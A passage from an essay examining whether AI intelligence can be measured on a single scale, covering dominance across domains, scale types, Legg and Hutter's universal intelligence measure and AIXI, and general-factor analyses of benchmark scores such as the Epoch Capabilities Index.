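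The parody refutes arguments that rest only on intelligence having many dimensions. But size differs from intelligence in two relevant ways.

Geometry links the different measures of size. A crate that is longer, wider and taller than another must also have a greater volume, and if both are filled with the same material, it will also be heavier. No comparable law requires a system that is good at proofs to be good at booking trains. Abilities might still be correlated, but researchers would have to test this, and it could be true of people but not of machines.

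Second, each measure of size has proper units. A jumbo jet is about 40 times as long as a person and roughly 2,500 times as heavy. How many times larger it is depends on the measure, but each ratio is meaningful and large. Most mental abilities have no unit like the metre or the kilogram.

The comparison between Mozart and a tree shrew is also less simple than it looks, because although Mozart was better at almost everything that people care about, a tree shrew might well be better at finding insects. Bostrom noted in 2014 that bats interpret sonar better than we do. AGI Friday accepts that adult humans aren't smarter than chimpanzees in every way, but argues that this stops mattering at some point, because humans can irrigate deserts and eradicate diseases, and chimpanzees survive only because humans let them. That may be true, but it replaces the claim that humans are ahead on every measure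 of intelligence with a claim about their power over the world, which is what Narayanan and Kapoor wanted to discuss in the first place.

### Ahead under every weighting

An example shows how much of the superintelligence claim holds without a single scale. Suppose we test two AI systems in four domains and set the score of human experts at 100 in each. System A is brilliant at mathematics but poor at errands, while system B is moderately better than the experts in all four domains.

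| | Mathematics | Programming | Medicine | Errands | Average, equal weights | Average, 70% on errands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| System A | 300 | 250 | 120 | 40 | 177.5 | 95 |
| System B | 150 | 150 | 150 | 150 | 150 | 150 |

If every domain counts equally, A is ahead of B by 177.5 to 150. If errands get 70% of the weight and the other domains 10% each, B is ahead by 150 to 95, and A falls below the human experts. If the other domains split the remaining weight evenly, A leads B until errands count for 40%, and leads the humans until errands count for about 67%. Chilson and Schwitzgebel are therefore right about A and B. Whether A or B is more intelligent depends on the weights, and no fact about either system determines what the weights should be.

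The ranking can change even if the weights don't. Suppose we count in doublings, so that a score of 200 is one doubling above the experts and 50 is one below. A is then 1.58 doublings ahead of the experts in mathematics, 1.32 in programming and 0.26 in medicine, but 1.32 behind in errands, for an average of 0.46. B is 0.58 ahead everywhere, so it now wins with equal weights.

But B beats the human experts under every weighting and with either way of counting, because it is better in each domain. One system dominates another if it is at least as good at every task and better at some. A dominant system comes out at least level under every possible weighting, and only a dominant system does, since a system that is worse at even one task will lose if we put nearly all the weight on that task. We can therefore rank B above people without knowing how errands compare with mathematics, because B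 is ahead in both.

Superintelligence defined by dominance therefore requires only a fair comparison within each domain, not a single scale. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that comparison for tasks like chess. They also use an ordering of this general kind, a "ladder of generality" that ranks methods of computing by how many tasks a programmer can get a computer to do with a given amount of effort. Each rung builds on the ones below it.

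Dominance leaves many pairs unranked. It ranks B above the human experts, but doesn't rank A above or below anyone. It also depends on how finely we divide the tasks, because finer divisions make exceptions more likely. For example, B's 150 in medicine could be an average of 240 for diagnosis and 60 for calming a frightened child, in which case B no longer dominates. One commenter on the AGI Friday post expects that even very skilled AI systems will always do some things that look incredibly dumb, and will learn to avoid situations where this matters, much as people turn on the lights before entering a dark room. If so, no AI system will ever strictly dominate humans, just as humans don't strictly dominate bats.

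This is presumably why Bostrom wrote "virtually all domains". One way to allow for exceptions is to limit the weights. If everyone agreed that no domain deserved more than 40% of the weight, A's lowest score would be 114, with 40% on errands, 40% on medicine and 20% on programming. A would therefore be ahead of the human experts under every weighting that anyone accepted. People who disagree about the exact weights might well agree on a limit like this, and they would then agree that A is above the human experts.

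Another way is to count tasks and require the system to be better at, say, 95% of them. But even if every AI in a long series is better than the one before by this standard, that alone doesn't guarantee that the last is better than the first. Suppose each new generation gains one point on 19 out of 20 tasks and loses 19 points on the other one, with a different task suffering each time. Every generation is better than the last at 95% of tasks. But after 19 generations, 19 of the tasks have each gained 18 points and lost 19, so the newest system is worse than the first at 95% of tasks. This is not a realistic forecast, because developers would notice if a whole skill collapsed with every release.

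### How far is "far past"?

Dominance shows that B is ahead of human experts, but not that B is far ahead. For that we need to know what the numbers mean, which depends on the kind of scale, and three kinds are common.

An ordinal scale gives only an order. The Mohs scale ranks minerals by which can scratch which, with topaz at 8, corundum at 9 and diamond at 10, but the difference in hardness between corundum and diamond is much bigger than that between topaz and corundum. On an interval scale, equal steps represent equal differences in the quantity measured. The difference between 10 and 20 degrees Celsius is the same as the difference between 20 and 30. But 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, because zero is the freezing point of water. A ratio scale, such as length or weight, has a true zero, so "twice as long" makes sense.

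Calling a system "more intelligent than any human" requires only a ranking. Calling it "far more intelligent" requires a way to compare gaps, as on an interval scale. The claim that all humans fit into a narrow band is also about gaps, so even a secure ranking of species can't support it. "A thousand times smarter" also requires a true zero, and it is hard to say whether a thermostat, a rock or anything else marks zero intelligence. IQ doesn't help, because it is basically a rank. Testers put people in order and then fit the order to a bell curve with an average of 100, so someone with an IQ of 140 is not twice as intelligent as someone with an IQ of 70.

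The same problem affects the "intelligence explosion". Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that intelligence can't grow exponentially unless we can order it along the vertical axis of a graph. Order alone isn't enough, because we can stretch an ordinal scale until any rising curve looks exponential, or squash it until the curve looks flat. In chess's Elo system, a player rated 400 points higher than an opponent should score about ten times as many points in their games. If a program gains 50 Elo points a year, its rating rises in a straight line, but its odds against a fixed opponent go up by a third each year, which is exponential growth. Whether chess programs are improving exponentially therefore depends on whether we plot ratings or odds.

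Forecasters can avoid some of this by replacing intelligence with a measure that already has sensible units, most commonly time, people or odds.

METR measures AI systems by how long a skilled human would need for the software tasks they can complete. Hours have a true zero, and "twice as long" means the same thing everywhere on the scale. But a task that takes twice as long isn't necessarily twice as hard, since a month of work may consist of many easy days. Human time also stops working as a measure when AI can do tasks that no human has ever managed, because nobody knows how long those tasks would take a person.

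Another substitute is the number of people a system could replace, which Kokotajlo and Lifland used to estimate that the best researcher is worth eight median ones. But this number depends heavily on the job. Ten people can dig about ten times as much ditch as one person, whereas a thousand average chess players who conferred on every move might still lose to Carlsen. Carlsen would then be worth more than a thousand people at chess and perhaps one at digging. Measuring the value of the labour instead brings in prices. Narayanan and Kapoor note that the value of work tends to drop drastically once machines can do it, so an AI could seem to become less capable simply because more copies of it were in use.

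Odds of winning have the strongest mathematical basis of these measures, since Elo ratings come close to a true interval scale. However, they only apply to contests, and most work has no opponent. Ratings also depend on who plays whom. Chess programs mostly play other programs and people mostly play other people, so the two sets of ratings don't have the same zero, and subtracting Magnus Carlsen's rating from a program's gives only a rough idea of the gap. The odds also depend on the game, since a superintelligence could do no better than draw against a careful child at noughts and crosses.

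A tester can also define "far" without units by choosing a stronger opponent. A chess program that can beat a grandmaster after giving up a knight is clearly far ahead of the grandmaster. Genewein and colleagues do much the same when they require a superintelligence to beat tens of thousands of experts who have ten years to work, rather than one expert by some number of points. The method needs only a ranking, but a tester has to apply it separately in each domain, because winning at chess without a knight is not evidence of ability in medicine.

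## The universal intelligence measure and its theoretical maximum

A single scale of intelligence requires deciding how much each task counts, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel think every such decision is arbitrary. In the most ambitious attempt to avoid arbitrary weights, *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter take the weights from the theory of computation rather than from human interests. Their measure gives every possible agent a score between 0 and 1, and an imaginary agent called AIXI has the highest possible score. If the measure works, superintelligence has a definite endpoint.

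### From games to a score

Legg and Hutter start from an informal definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The agent is whatever makes the choices, such as a program, an animal or a person at a keyboard, and the environment is everything it interacts with. In each cycle, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward (a number between 0 and 1), and the agent responds with an action. In every environment, the agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible. The environment determines what earns a reward, so the same framework covers chess, mazes and running a shop.

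In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land. With fair coins, the best guess is always one head, which is right half the time. But if each coin lands heads 80% of the time, two heads come up in 64% of rounds, so an agent that notices the bias and switches its guess to two will earn more than one that doesn't.

Which of two agents is better can depend on how much later rewards count. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per round, while another explores for 80 rounds, earning 0.2 on average, and then earns 1.0 in every round. After 100 rounds the first agent is ahead by 90 to 36, but the second overtakes it after round 640. The usual solution is to discount later rewards by a fixed percentage per round, but somebody has to choose the percentage. Legg and Hutter instead include only environments whose total reward can never exceed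 1, so each environment has its own time preference built in.

Legg and Hutter also include only computable environments, which a computer program could simulate given enough time and memory. These environments can involve chance, because a program can calculate the odds of a fair coin flip even though it can't predict the result. They argue that the restriction matters little, since no known law of physics is uncomputable in this sense.

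There are infinitely many computable environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. IQ tests rely on the same principle. Someone who sees the series 2, 4, 6, 8 should continue it with 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives those four numbers, followed by 58.

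Legg and Hutter measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces something. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print zeros in a loop, whereas a trillion random digits almost certainly have no short description. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so the weight is 1/2 for one bit, 1/4 for two and 1/8 for three. An agent's universal intelligence is the weighted sum of its expected rewards:

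Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, K(μ) is the environment's complexity, and V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in it. The sum runs over all computable environments.

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, scores very low because chess is only one fairly complex environment and Deep Blue can't do anything else. Legg and Hutter show that it scores below a crude learning program that records which action has earned the most reward after each observation and repeats that action 90% of the time. They think this is the right result for a measure of general intelligence.

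### AIXI

AIXI, which Hutter first described in 2000, treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about which environment it is in, with the weights above as initial probabilities. After each observation, it uses Bayes' rule to lower the probability of hypotheses that predicted the observation badly and raise the others. It then considers every possible sequence of future actions and observations, and chooses the next action with the highest expected total reward. It explores only when it expects the information to bring in more reward than it gives up by exploring.

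No agent can score higher than AIXI, because AIXI maximises expected reward under the same weights that the measure uses. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that they derived the measure from an earlier ranking of agents, which Hutter had designed to reflect AIXI's equations.

AIXI is also the best agent only on average. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?" Players get the note only if they say yes. By the thirteenth note, any sensible player will say yes, but the questioner secretly plans to shoot anyone who does. A less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive. Intelligence in Legg and Hutter's sense means making the best bet on the available evidence, which can still turn out badly.

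Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, base their continuum of intelligence on this theory. They place human-level AI somewhere on it, superintelligence well above that, and AIXI at the end. No computer can run AIXI, so real systems can only approach it from below. They point out that AIXI is a learning method, so we should compare it with a method of training AI rather than a finished model. A large language model might well do better than AIXI on a particular set of tests, but if both have learned from the same data, AIXI must eventually do better as the set becomes broader.

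### Changing the language

The shortest program for an environment depends on the reference machine, the universal computer that runs the program. Suppose there are only three environments. Agent P does well in the first and badly in the other two, while agent Q does the reverse. The environments have complexities of 1, 2 and 3 bits on one reference machine, and 3, 1 and 2 bits on another.

| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Environment 3 | Score, first machine | Score, second machine |
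|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent P's expected reward | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.525 | 0.2625 |
| Agent Q's expected reward | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4875 | 0.7125 |
| Weight, first machine | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | | |
| Weight, second machine | 1/8 | 1/2 | 1/4 | | |

P is more intelligent on the first machine and Q on the second, although neither agent has changed.

For some purposes, the choice of machine hardly matters. Any universal computer can run another's programs with a translator, so changing the machine increases any complexity by at most the length of the translator. An ideal predictor that uses these weights to guess the next digit of a computable sequence will make only a finite number of mistakes. Changing the machine adds at most a fixed number more, so the predictor still eventually gets every digit right.

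An agent that acts can't rely on this, because it may never find out that it was wrong. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Jan Leike and Hutter construct reference machines that make AIXI behave absurdly. One machine gives a very short program to the hypothesis that the world is normal as long as the agent follows some rule, such as "do nothing", but that breaking the rule means zero reward forever. If AIXI starts out 99% sure of this hypothesis, it expects at most about 1% of the maximum possible reward from breaking the rule, so it will do nothing for as long as it expects more than that from doing nothing. It never sees evidence against the hypothesis, because the hypothesis makes the same predictions as the normal world until the rule is broken. The rule could also be to guess only every third digit of a sequence correctly, in which case AIXI would do worse than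 someone tossing a coin.

A badly chosen machine can therefore bring AIXI's score arbitrarily close to the minimum. We can also lower the score by keeping AIXI fixed and changing the machine that the measure uses. That machine could give 99.9% of the weight to an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to full reward forever. AIXI would then score at most 0.001, while an agent that takes a different first action and then does nothing would score at least 0.999. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), concludes that there can be no theorem for AIXI like the one that protects prediction from a bad choice of machine.

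Dominance doesn't solve this problem either. Leike and Hutter prove that if all computable environments count, no agent dominates any other. For any two agents that behave differently, one environment waits until their actions first differ, then gives the first agent full reward forever and the second nothing, while another environment does the reverse. An AI can therefore be ahead of humans at everything only if "everything" excludes most of these environments. Excluding them loses little, since nobody needs help with environments that exist only to punish them, but someone has to choose which environments to include.

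Allowing only natural reference machines would exclude these, which Leike and Hutter agree are unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of "natural". One attempt looked for a stable average over all machines, based on how easily each simulates the others, but no such average exists. Another proposal requires short translators to and from some ordinary machine, but somebody has to choose that machine, and the requirement might not exclude the bad machines anyway. In the example with 99% certainty, the bad machine needs only about 7 extra bits to run ordinary programs. The length of the translator in the other direction depends largely on how long the rule takes to describe, and "do nothing" is a short rule.

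In 2007, Legg and Hutter accepted that changing the reference machine could change the ranking of agents, but they expected the effect on highly intelligent agents to be small if the machines were simple. That may be true. Leike and Hutter show that bad machines exist, but they don't show that switching between two ordinary programming languages would change whether a person ranks above a mouse. However, no theorem guarantees that ordinary languages will give the same ranking, so the measure is a family of scales, one for each reference machine. Leike and Hutter accept this when they call AIXI "a relative theory".

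### Free lunches and other worlds

Some critics argue that the "no free lunch" theorems, which Goldfeder and colleagues cite in favour of specialised systems, also make universal intelligence impossible. The theorems apply when every possible problem counts equally. For example, if all eight sequences of three binary digits are equally likely, seeing 00 doesn't help anyone predict the third digit, because 000 and 001 have the same probability. Every method of guessing is then right half the time.

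Legg and Hutter reply that their environments don't count equally. Suppose that 000 and 111 each have a probability of 1/4, because they are simpler, and the other six sequences have 1/12 each. After 00, another 0 is three times as likely as a 1. Someone who always guesses that a repeated digit will repeat again, and guesses at random after 01 and 10, is right two-thirds of the time overall.

This reply works, but it makes the choice of weights even more important. One method can be better than another only because some problems count more, so anyone who doesn't accept the weights has no reason to accept the ranking. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the link between intelligence and performance in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Majumdar uses no-free-lunch results against the claim that an AGI could learn any task.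 If we allow every task, Majumdar argues, some are impossible for any algorithm, and if we restrict the tasks until one system can do them all, its success is due mostly to the restriction. Legg and Hutter avoid the first problem because they only require an agent to do well on average. They still face the second, because their weights, like a restriction on tasks, determine which agents do well.

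Another objection is that we live in only one of these worlds. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that nobody would want to ride in a self-driving car controlled by AIXI, because systems that already know a lot about Earth will do better here. But this compares systems that have learned about Earth with an AIXI that has learned nothing. According to Genewein and colleagues, a fair comparison would give AIXI the same training data. AIXI would then start with most of its probability on worlds with roads and pedestrians, although training couldn't remove every bad assumption about actions it had never seen anyone try.

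Genewein and colleagues also suggest that people who find "all computable tasks" too broad could count only tasks of current and future human interest. A strict limit would invalidate many of AIXI's guarantees, while a softer version would keep all the tasks and give the interesting ones more weight. Either version is sensible, but it gives up the measure's main attraction, which is that Legg and Hutter's weights were meant not to depend on any culture or species. Human interest depends on both, so we would again have to decide how much errands count compared with mathematics.

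### An agent that no computer can run

Nobody can calculate universal intelligence exactly, even in principle. To be sure that a program is the shortest one for its purpose, we would have to know what every shorter program does. Some of these run for a very long time, and Turing proved that no general method can tell which of them will ever finish. AIXI can't be calculated exactly either, because its initial probabilities also depend on the lengths of such shortest programs.

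Legg and Hutter reply that a definition doesn't have to be a test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no pattern that would let us compress it, and no test can confirm that a sequence is random, because there may always be a pattern the test missed. If they instead defined randomness by a fixed list of tests, someone could construct a sequence that passed every test but followed an obvious rule. This reply seems right, because the measure can be coherent even though its incomputability makes it hard to use.

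To test an agent in practice, Legg and Hutter suggest running it in randomly generated environments and weighting each result by the length of the program that defines the environment. Legg and Veness (2011) developed a practical version of the measure in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. It can only sample the environments, so its results are estimates.

Leike and Hutter prove that, under a version of the measure that discounts later rewards, a computer can in theory run an agent that scores as close to AIXI as we like. The agent looks up what AIXI would do for a fixed number of steps and then stops pursuing reward. If rewards lose 5% of their value with each step, everything after step 90 is worth less than 1% of the total, so a table covering 90 steps brings the agent within 0.01 of AIXI's score. But even if the environment could send only one of two signals at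 each step, the table would need about 10^27 entries, and there is no general method for working them out.

It follows that no computable agent is the most intelligent one, because another computable agent always scores higher. Computable agents can still approach the maximum score from below. Genewein and colleagues note that some algorithms are guaranteed to get closer to AIXI with more computing power, but the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing amounts of it for steady gains.

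They do see one connection with present AI. Much of what AIXI does is predict what comes next, and companies train language models to predict text from a huge range of sources. Such training might roughly approximate AIXI's predictor, with planning added afterwards. They think this is some reason to expect that present methods could lead to superintelligence, but say the argument is incomplete and inconclusive.

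### An agent outside its own world

Another limitation of AIXI is that its definition places it outside the environment it acts on. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare it to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't expect anything in the game to change how their mind works. But a real AI runs on a computer that is part of the world, and things in the world can damage or reprogram it.

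AIXI considers only computable hypotheses, but it is not itself computable, so none of them correctly describes a world that contains AIXI. If two AIXIs played each other at cards, neither would have a correct hypothesis about its opponent, so the usual guarantee that its predictions become accurate wouldn't apply.

A simple solution is to have the agent use one model to predict both its own actions and everything else. Wyeth and Hutter show that this can fail in an almost trivial environment, where the agent chooses 0 or 1 and receives its choice as the reward. For some sequences of choices, the model never learns that the reward equals the choice. However, those sequences are uncomputable and the proof assumes that an adversary picks them, so the agent might never produce one. Wyeth and Hutter also show that a technical adjustment to the model's probabilities lets it learn any environment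 that doesn't involve chance.

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) give the most complete solution so far in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. Their agent's hypotheses are whole universes that include the agent. This could be circular, because the agent's predictions depend on universes containing agents that use those same predictions. To avoid this, they introduce an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions such as "is the probability that the next digit is 1 greater than 0.7?" When the probability is exactly 0.7, the oracle may answer at random, which prevents paradoxes. They prove that a consistent set of answers exists. The agent's predictions become accurate in any universe that a program with this oracle can generate.

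Such agents can behave quite differently from AIXI. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, so the standard advice is to betray. Yet both do better if neither betrays than if both do. An agent that knows it is playing against an exact copy of itself can reason that the copy will make the same choice, and so cooperate.

Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge that their agents are still incomputable and must all share the same oracle. They also find that self-knowledge could make the problem of rules like "do nothing" worse, because the agent might take its own departure from the rule as evidence that it lives in a bad universe. How such an agent could safely rewrite itself is still an open question. Wyeth and Hutter note that reflective AIXI, an earlier solution that also uses an oracle, has unlimited computing power, so it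 isn't clear how the theory applies to recursive self-improvement. Real AI systems improve themselves partly by making better use of limited computing power, which these agents don't need to do. The theory therefore offers little help in predicting how fast an intelligence explosion would go.

### Where humans would stand

Legg and Hutter don't know how well a human would score. They expect people to do well in extremely simple environments. But much of the human brain is specialised for handling information from the senses, so they suggest people might not score much higher than some learning programs.

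The closest thing to a measurement that Legg and Hutter describe is the C-Test, a set of letter puzzles. José Hernández-Orallo calculated the puzzles' complexity with a computable substitute for Kolmogorov complexity. The series a, d, g, j (the next letter is m) has a complexity of 9, and the series c, a, b, d, b, c, c, e, c, d (the next letter is d) has a complexity of 14. According to Legg and Hutter, people's results on the test were reasonable, but the test covers only prediction, not action.

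The maximum score also limits how far any system could surpass humans on this measure. If humans scored 0.7 and AIXI 0.8, no system could be more than 0.1 ahead of us. That gap might still be an enormous difference in practice, because most of the score comes from very simple environments. If describing chess and an opponent took 1,000 bits, playing perfectly instead of never winning would raise the score by less than 10^−300. Two agents could therefore have almost the same score even though one could run a hospital and the other couldn't navigate a building.

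Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong if they mean that no one-dimensional scale of intelligence could exist. Legg and Hutter's measure is one, and it has a well-defined maximum for a given reference machine. But the existence of a maximum doesn't show that humans are far below it on any scale that matters to them, or that physics and budgets allow machines to get much closer. Genewein and colleagues don't claim that it does. They say that they don't use the measure literally, and they judge what would count as a superintelligence by comparison with human experts.

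## What benchmark scores show about a general ability in AI systems

Even if no theory supplies a correct scale of intelligence, one number might still summarise the abilities of existing AI systems. If the models that do better at mathematics also do better at law, programming and science, most ways of weighting those subjects will give nearly the same ranking. Companies and researchers test each new model on dozens of benchmarks (standard sets of tasks with a scoring rule), so we have plenty of data to check whether this pattern holds.

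### How to find a general factor

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He proposed that a single general ability, *g*, contributes to performance on all of them. Researchers look for the same pattern in AI, with models in place of people and benchmarks in place of mental tests.

Suppose four models take three tests.

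| Model | Mathematics | Programming | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| X | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| Y | 60 | 40 | 60 |
| Z | 80 | 80 | 80 |

Mathematics has a correlation of 0.8 with each of the other tests, while programming and law have a correlation of 0.4 with each other. (A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise in perfect step, and 0 means that they have no such relation.) To find the general factor, we look for the weighted sum of the three scores that varies most from model to model. These tests already have the same average and spread, but real data would first need to be rescaled. The best weights here are about 0.64 for mathematics and 0.54 for each of the others. The resulting sum, called the first principal component, accounts for 78% of the variation in the table. If the tests were unrelated and we had many models, it would account for about a third. It ranks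 the models Z, Y, X, W, which is a fair summary but does not show that X scores higher than Y in programming.

A strong general factor doesn't prove that one ability causes all the scores. Suppose there are nine unrelated skills, and each of three tests draws equally on six of them. The first test uses skills 1 to 6, the second uses 4 to 9, and the third uses 1 to 3 and 7 to 9. Any two tests share three skills, so their correlation is 0.5, and the first component accounts for two-thirds of the variation. Yet no skill appears in all three tests. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson made this kind of argument against Spearman in 1916. Other psychologists have argued that separate abilities help each other grow, as when reading helps a child learn history. This would also produce correlations without a common source. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) therefore distinguishes the statistical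 pattern, which is very well established in people, from a single mental capacity that would explain it, which is still disputed.

### How strong the factor is in AI

Krakauer collected scores for 39 language models released between 2019 and 2025. Nineteen of them had complete results on five tests, which covered general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. The first component accounted for 90% of the variation in scores, compared with 40–60% in typical studies of people.

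Some of this correlation reflects when the models were released. Later models scored higher than early ones across the tests, so any two tests would correlate. When Krakauer removed the part of each score that a steady trend over time could predict, the first component still accounted for 77% of the variance.

Larger samples give similar results. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor accounts for 75% of the variation across 156 models and ten benchmarks. A 2024 study of 591 models and 12 benchmarks by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac, which Krakauer cites, put the figure at about 66%. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports almost 70%, but also finds that up to three components account for more variation than they would in random data of the same size. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical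 Methodology* (2025) finds a single general factor, plus an extra link between two tests that depend heavily on knowledge.

However, the comparison with people overstates the strength of the general factor in AI systems, because Krakauer's sample covers a wide range of ability. It runs from Llama 2, a weak model by 2025 standards, to o1-preview, one of the first models trained to reason at length before answering. A sample of people ranging from toddlers to professors would also have a very strong general factor.

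Krakauer thinks the factor is weakening as companies specialise. On four of the tests, the first component's share of the variance fell from 92% among models from 2023 and early 2024 to 80% among those from mid-2024 and 64% among later ones. But the last group contains only four models, and random scores for four models would quite often give a first component that large. Some of the tests had also become too easy by then, and scores on a test can't correlate with scores on other tests if every model passes it.

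Krakauer's evidence for specialisation hidden under the general factor is weaker than it looks. After Krakauer removed that factor, seven of the ten pairs of tests had negative correlations, with an average of −0.24. But when five tests contribute about equally to a factor, removing it forces the remaining correlations to average about −0.25, whatever the models are like. It is more informative that competition mathematics still had a clear positive correlation with graduate science, as did school arithmetic with programming. So there are probably some narrower abilities beneath the general one, but this sample is too small to say much about them.

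### Benchmark stitching and the Epoch index

A factor analysis of this kind needs models that have taken the same tests, which is a problem because tests wear out so quickly. A test that separated the models of 2021 is now trivial, and the models of 2021 would score zero on the tests that separate those of today. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, solve this by "stitching" tests together. They give each model an ability C and each test a difficulty D, both on the same scale, along with a slope α for each test. The predicted score is

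score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose ability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. If the slope is 2, a model one unit above the difficulty should score 88%, and a model one unit below should score 12%. A steep slope means most of the test's tasks are about equally hard, so a small gain in ability takes a model from failing nearly all of them to passing nearly all.

A computer adjusts the abilities and difficulties until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 real scores, for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which is only about a fifth of the possible combinations. If two models were never tested on the same benchmark, the method can still compare them through other models that were tested on some of the benchmarks used for each.

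Ho and colleagues acknowledge that no single number can fully describe a model's abilities, but they found that one number can account for much of the variation in benchmark scores. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the predictions account for 81% of the variation on average. Because the ability numbers were estimated partly from those scores, this shows a good fit rather than successful forecasting. A tougher test used METR's measure of the length of software tasks a model can complete. Ho and colleagues fitted a line relating ability to the logarithm of task length on about 60% of the models. On the rest, the line accounted for 85% of the variation, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks with enough data.

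The research group Epoch AI uses this method for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has described the index as a graph that tries to represent all of AI progress. The fit doesn't determine the scale's zero or the size of its unit, so Epoch AI set them by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The index is meant as an interval scale, like Celsius, so a model at 160 isn't twice as capable as one at 80. In theory, a gain from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150, although this depends on the S-shaped curve that Ho and colleagues assumed. When Epoch AI launched the index, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's task length.

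Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared the top score of 169 in late October 2026. Google's Gemini 4 Argon was three points behind. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have since taken the top two places. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived in September 2024, up from 6 points a year before that. It fitted the newer trend to record-setting models released up to June 2026. For late October, that trend gave a score of 167, with a 90% range of 164 to 173, so the actual score of 169 was well within the range.

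The choice of tests still affects the result. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, even with the same models and questions. Scores also change when new results come in. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave the model an initial score of 166, not 169.

### Jagged profiles

Epoch AI also publishes separate scores for some domains. Lee reports a mathematics score of 170 for GPT-6 Astra, meaning it did as well on mathematics tests as expected of a model with a general score of 170. It scored 164 for software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. The gap between Astra's two scores equals about five months of progress at the current rate, so on this evidence the best models are only slightly uneven across domains.

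Ho and colleagues cite an analysis by Greg Burnham of Epoch AI, who found that two components account for most of the variation in benchmark scores. One is general capability. The other reflects a pattern in the unevenness. Burnham named it "Claudiness" because Claude models tended to be strong at coding but weaker at vision and mathematics than their general scores would suggest.

But most of these tests set well-defined problems, and larger gaps appear on other tests. Artificial Analysis, a firm that runs its own tests, reports in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra gained five points over its predecessor on the firm's general index but none on its coding index. The smaller GPT-6.2 Sol gained two points on the general index and lost three on coding. Sol also beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 78 to 75 on a set of robotics tasks, despite a lower general score.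 *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on a benchmark covering 11 commercially valuable domains, from chip design to law, but shows it doing badly in one of them, software engineering.

GPT-6.2 Astra's results are uneven. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis had general-purpose models steer a simulated humanoid robot through ten tasks. Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 episodes. It is also one of the two most accurate models on the firm's test of factual knowledge. But when it didn't answer a question correctly, it gave a wrong answer 59% of the time instead of admitting that it didn't know. The firm's October figure for Gemini 4 Argon was 4%.

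This contrast partly reflects how readily each model guesses when it doesn't know the answer. A model that always said "I don't know" would never guess wrong, but nobody would call it intelligent. Developers can also change this habit quickly. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the rate had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by four points. But knowing what one doesn't know is also an ability, and it matters a great deal to anyone relying on the answers. Between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, the rate rose from 51% to 59% while the general score went up, which suggests that this ability doesn't simply follow the general one.

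AI models show other weaknesses on real work. Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, with one attempt at each and about as much context as a new employee would get. Mantell and Stewart report that the best models did well at coding and data analysis but fell short when they had to design an informative experiment or interpret its results. A second round included the two models that had most recently led the ECI. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models met the standard for employees. In July, *The Epoch Brief* (2026) also reported that models struggled to get better at a complex board game by playing it, though results like this can go out of date within months.

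These weaknesses are compatible with a strong general factor, because the correlation between two tests doesn't depend on how high the scores are. Suppose every model's score on errands were a tenth of its score on mathematics. The two tests would be perfectly correlated, and a single factor would account for all the variation, even though every model did badly on errands. A general factor means that the model that is best at one thing is usually best at others. It doesn't show that any model is good at everything, which Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires.

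### Capability and generality

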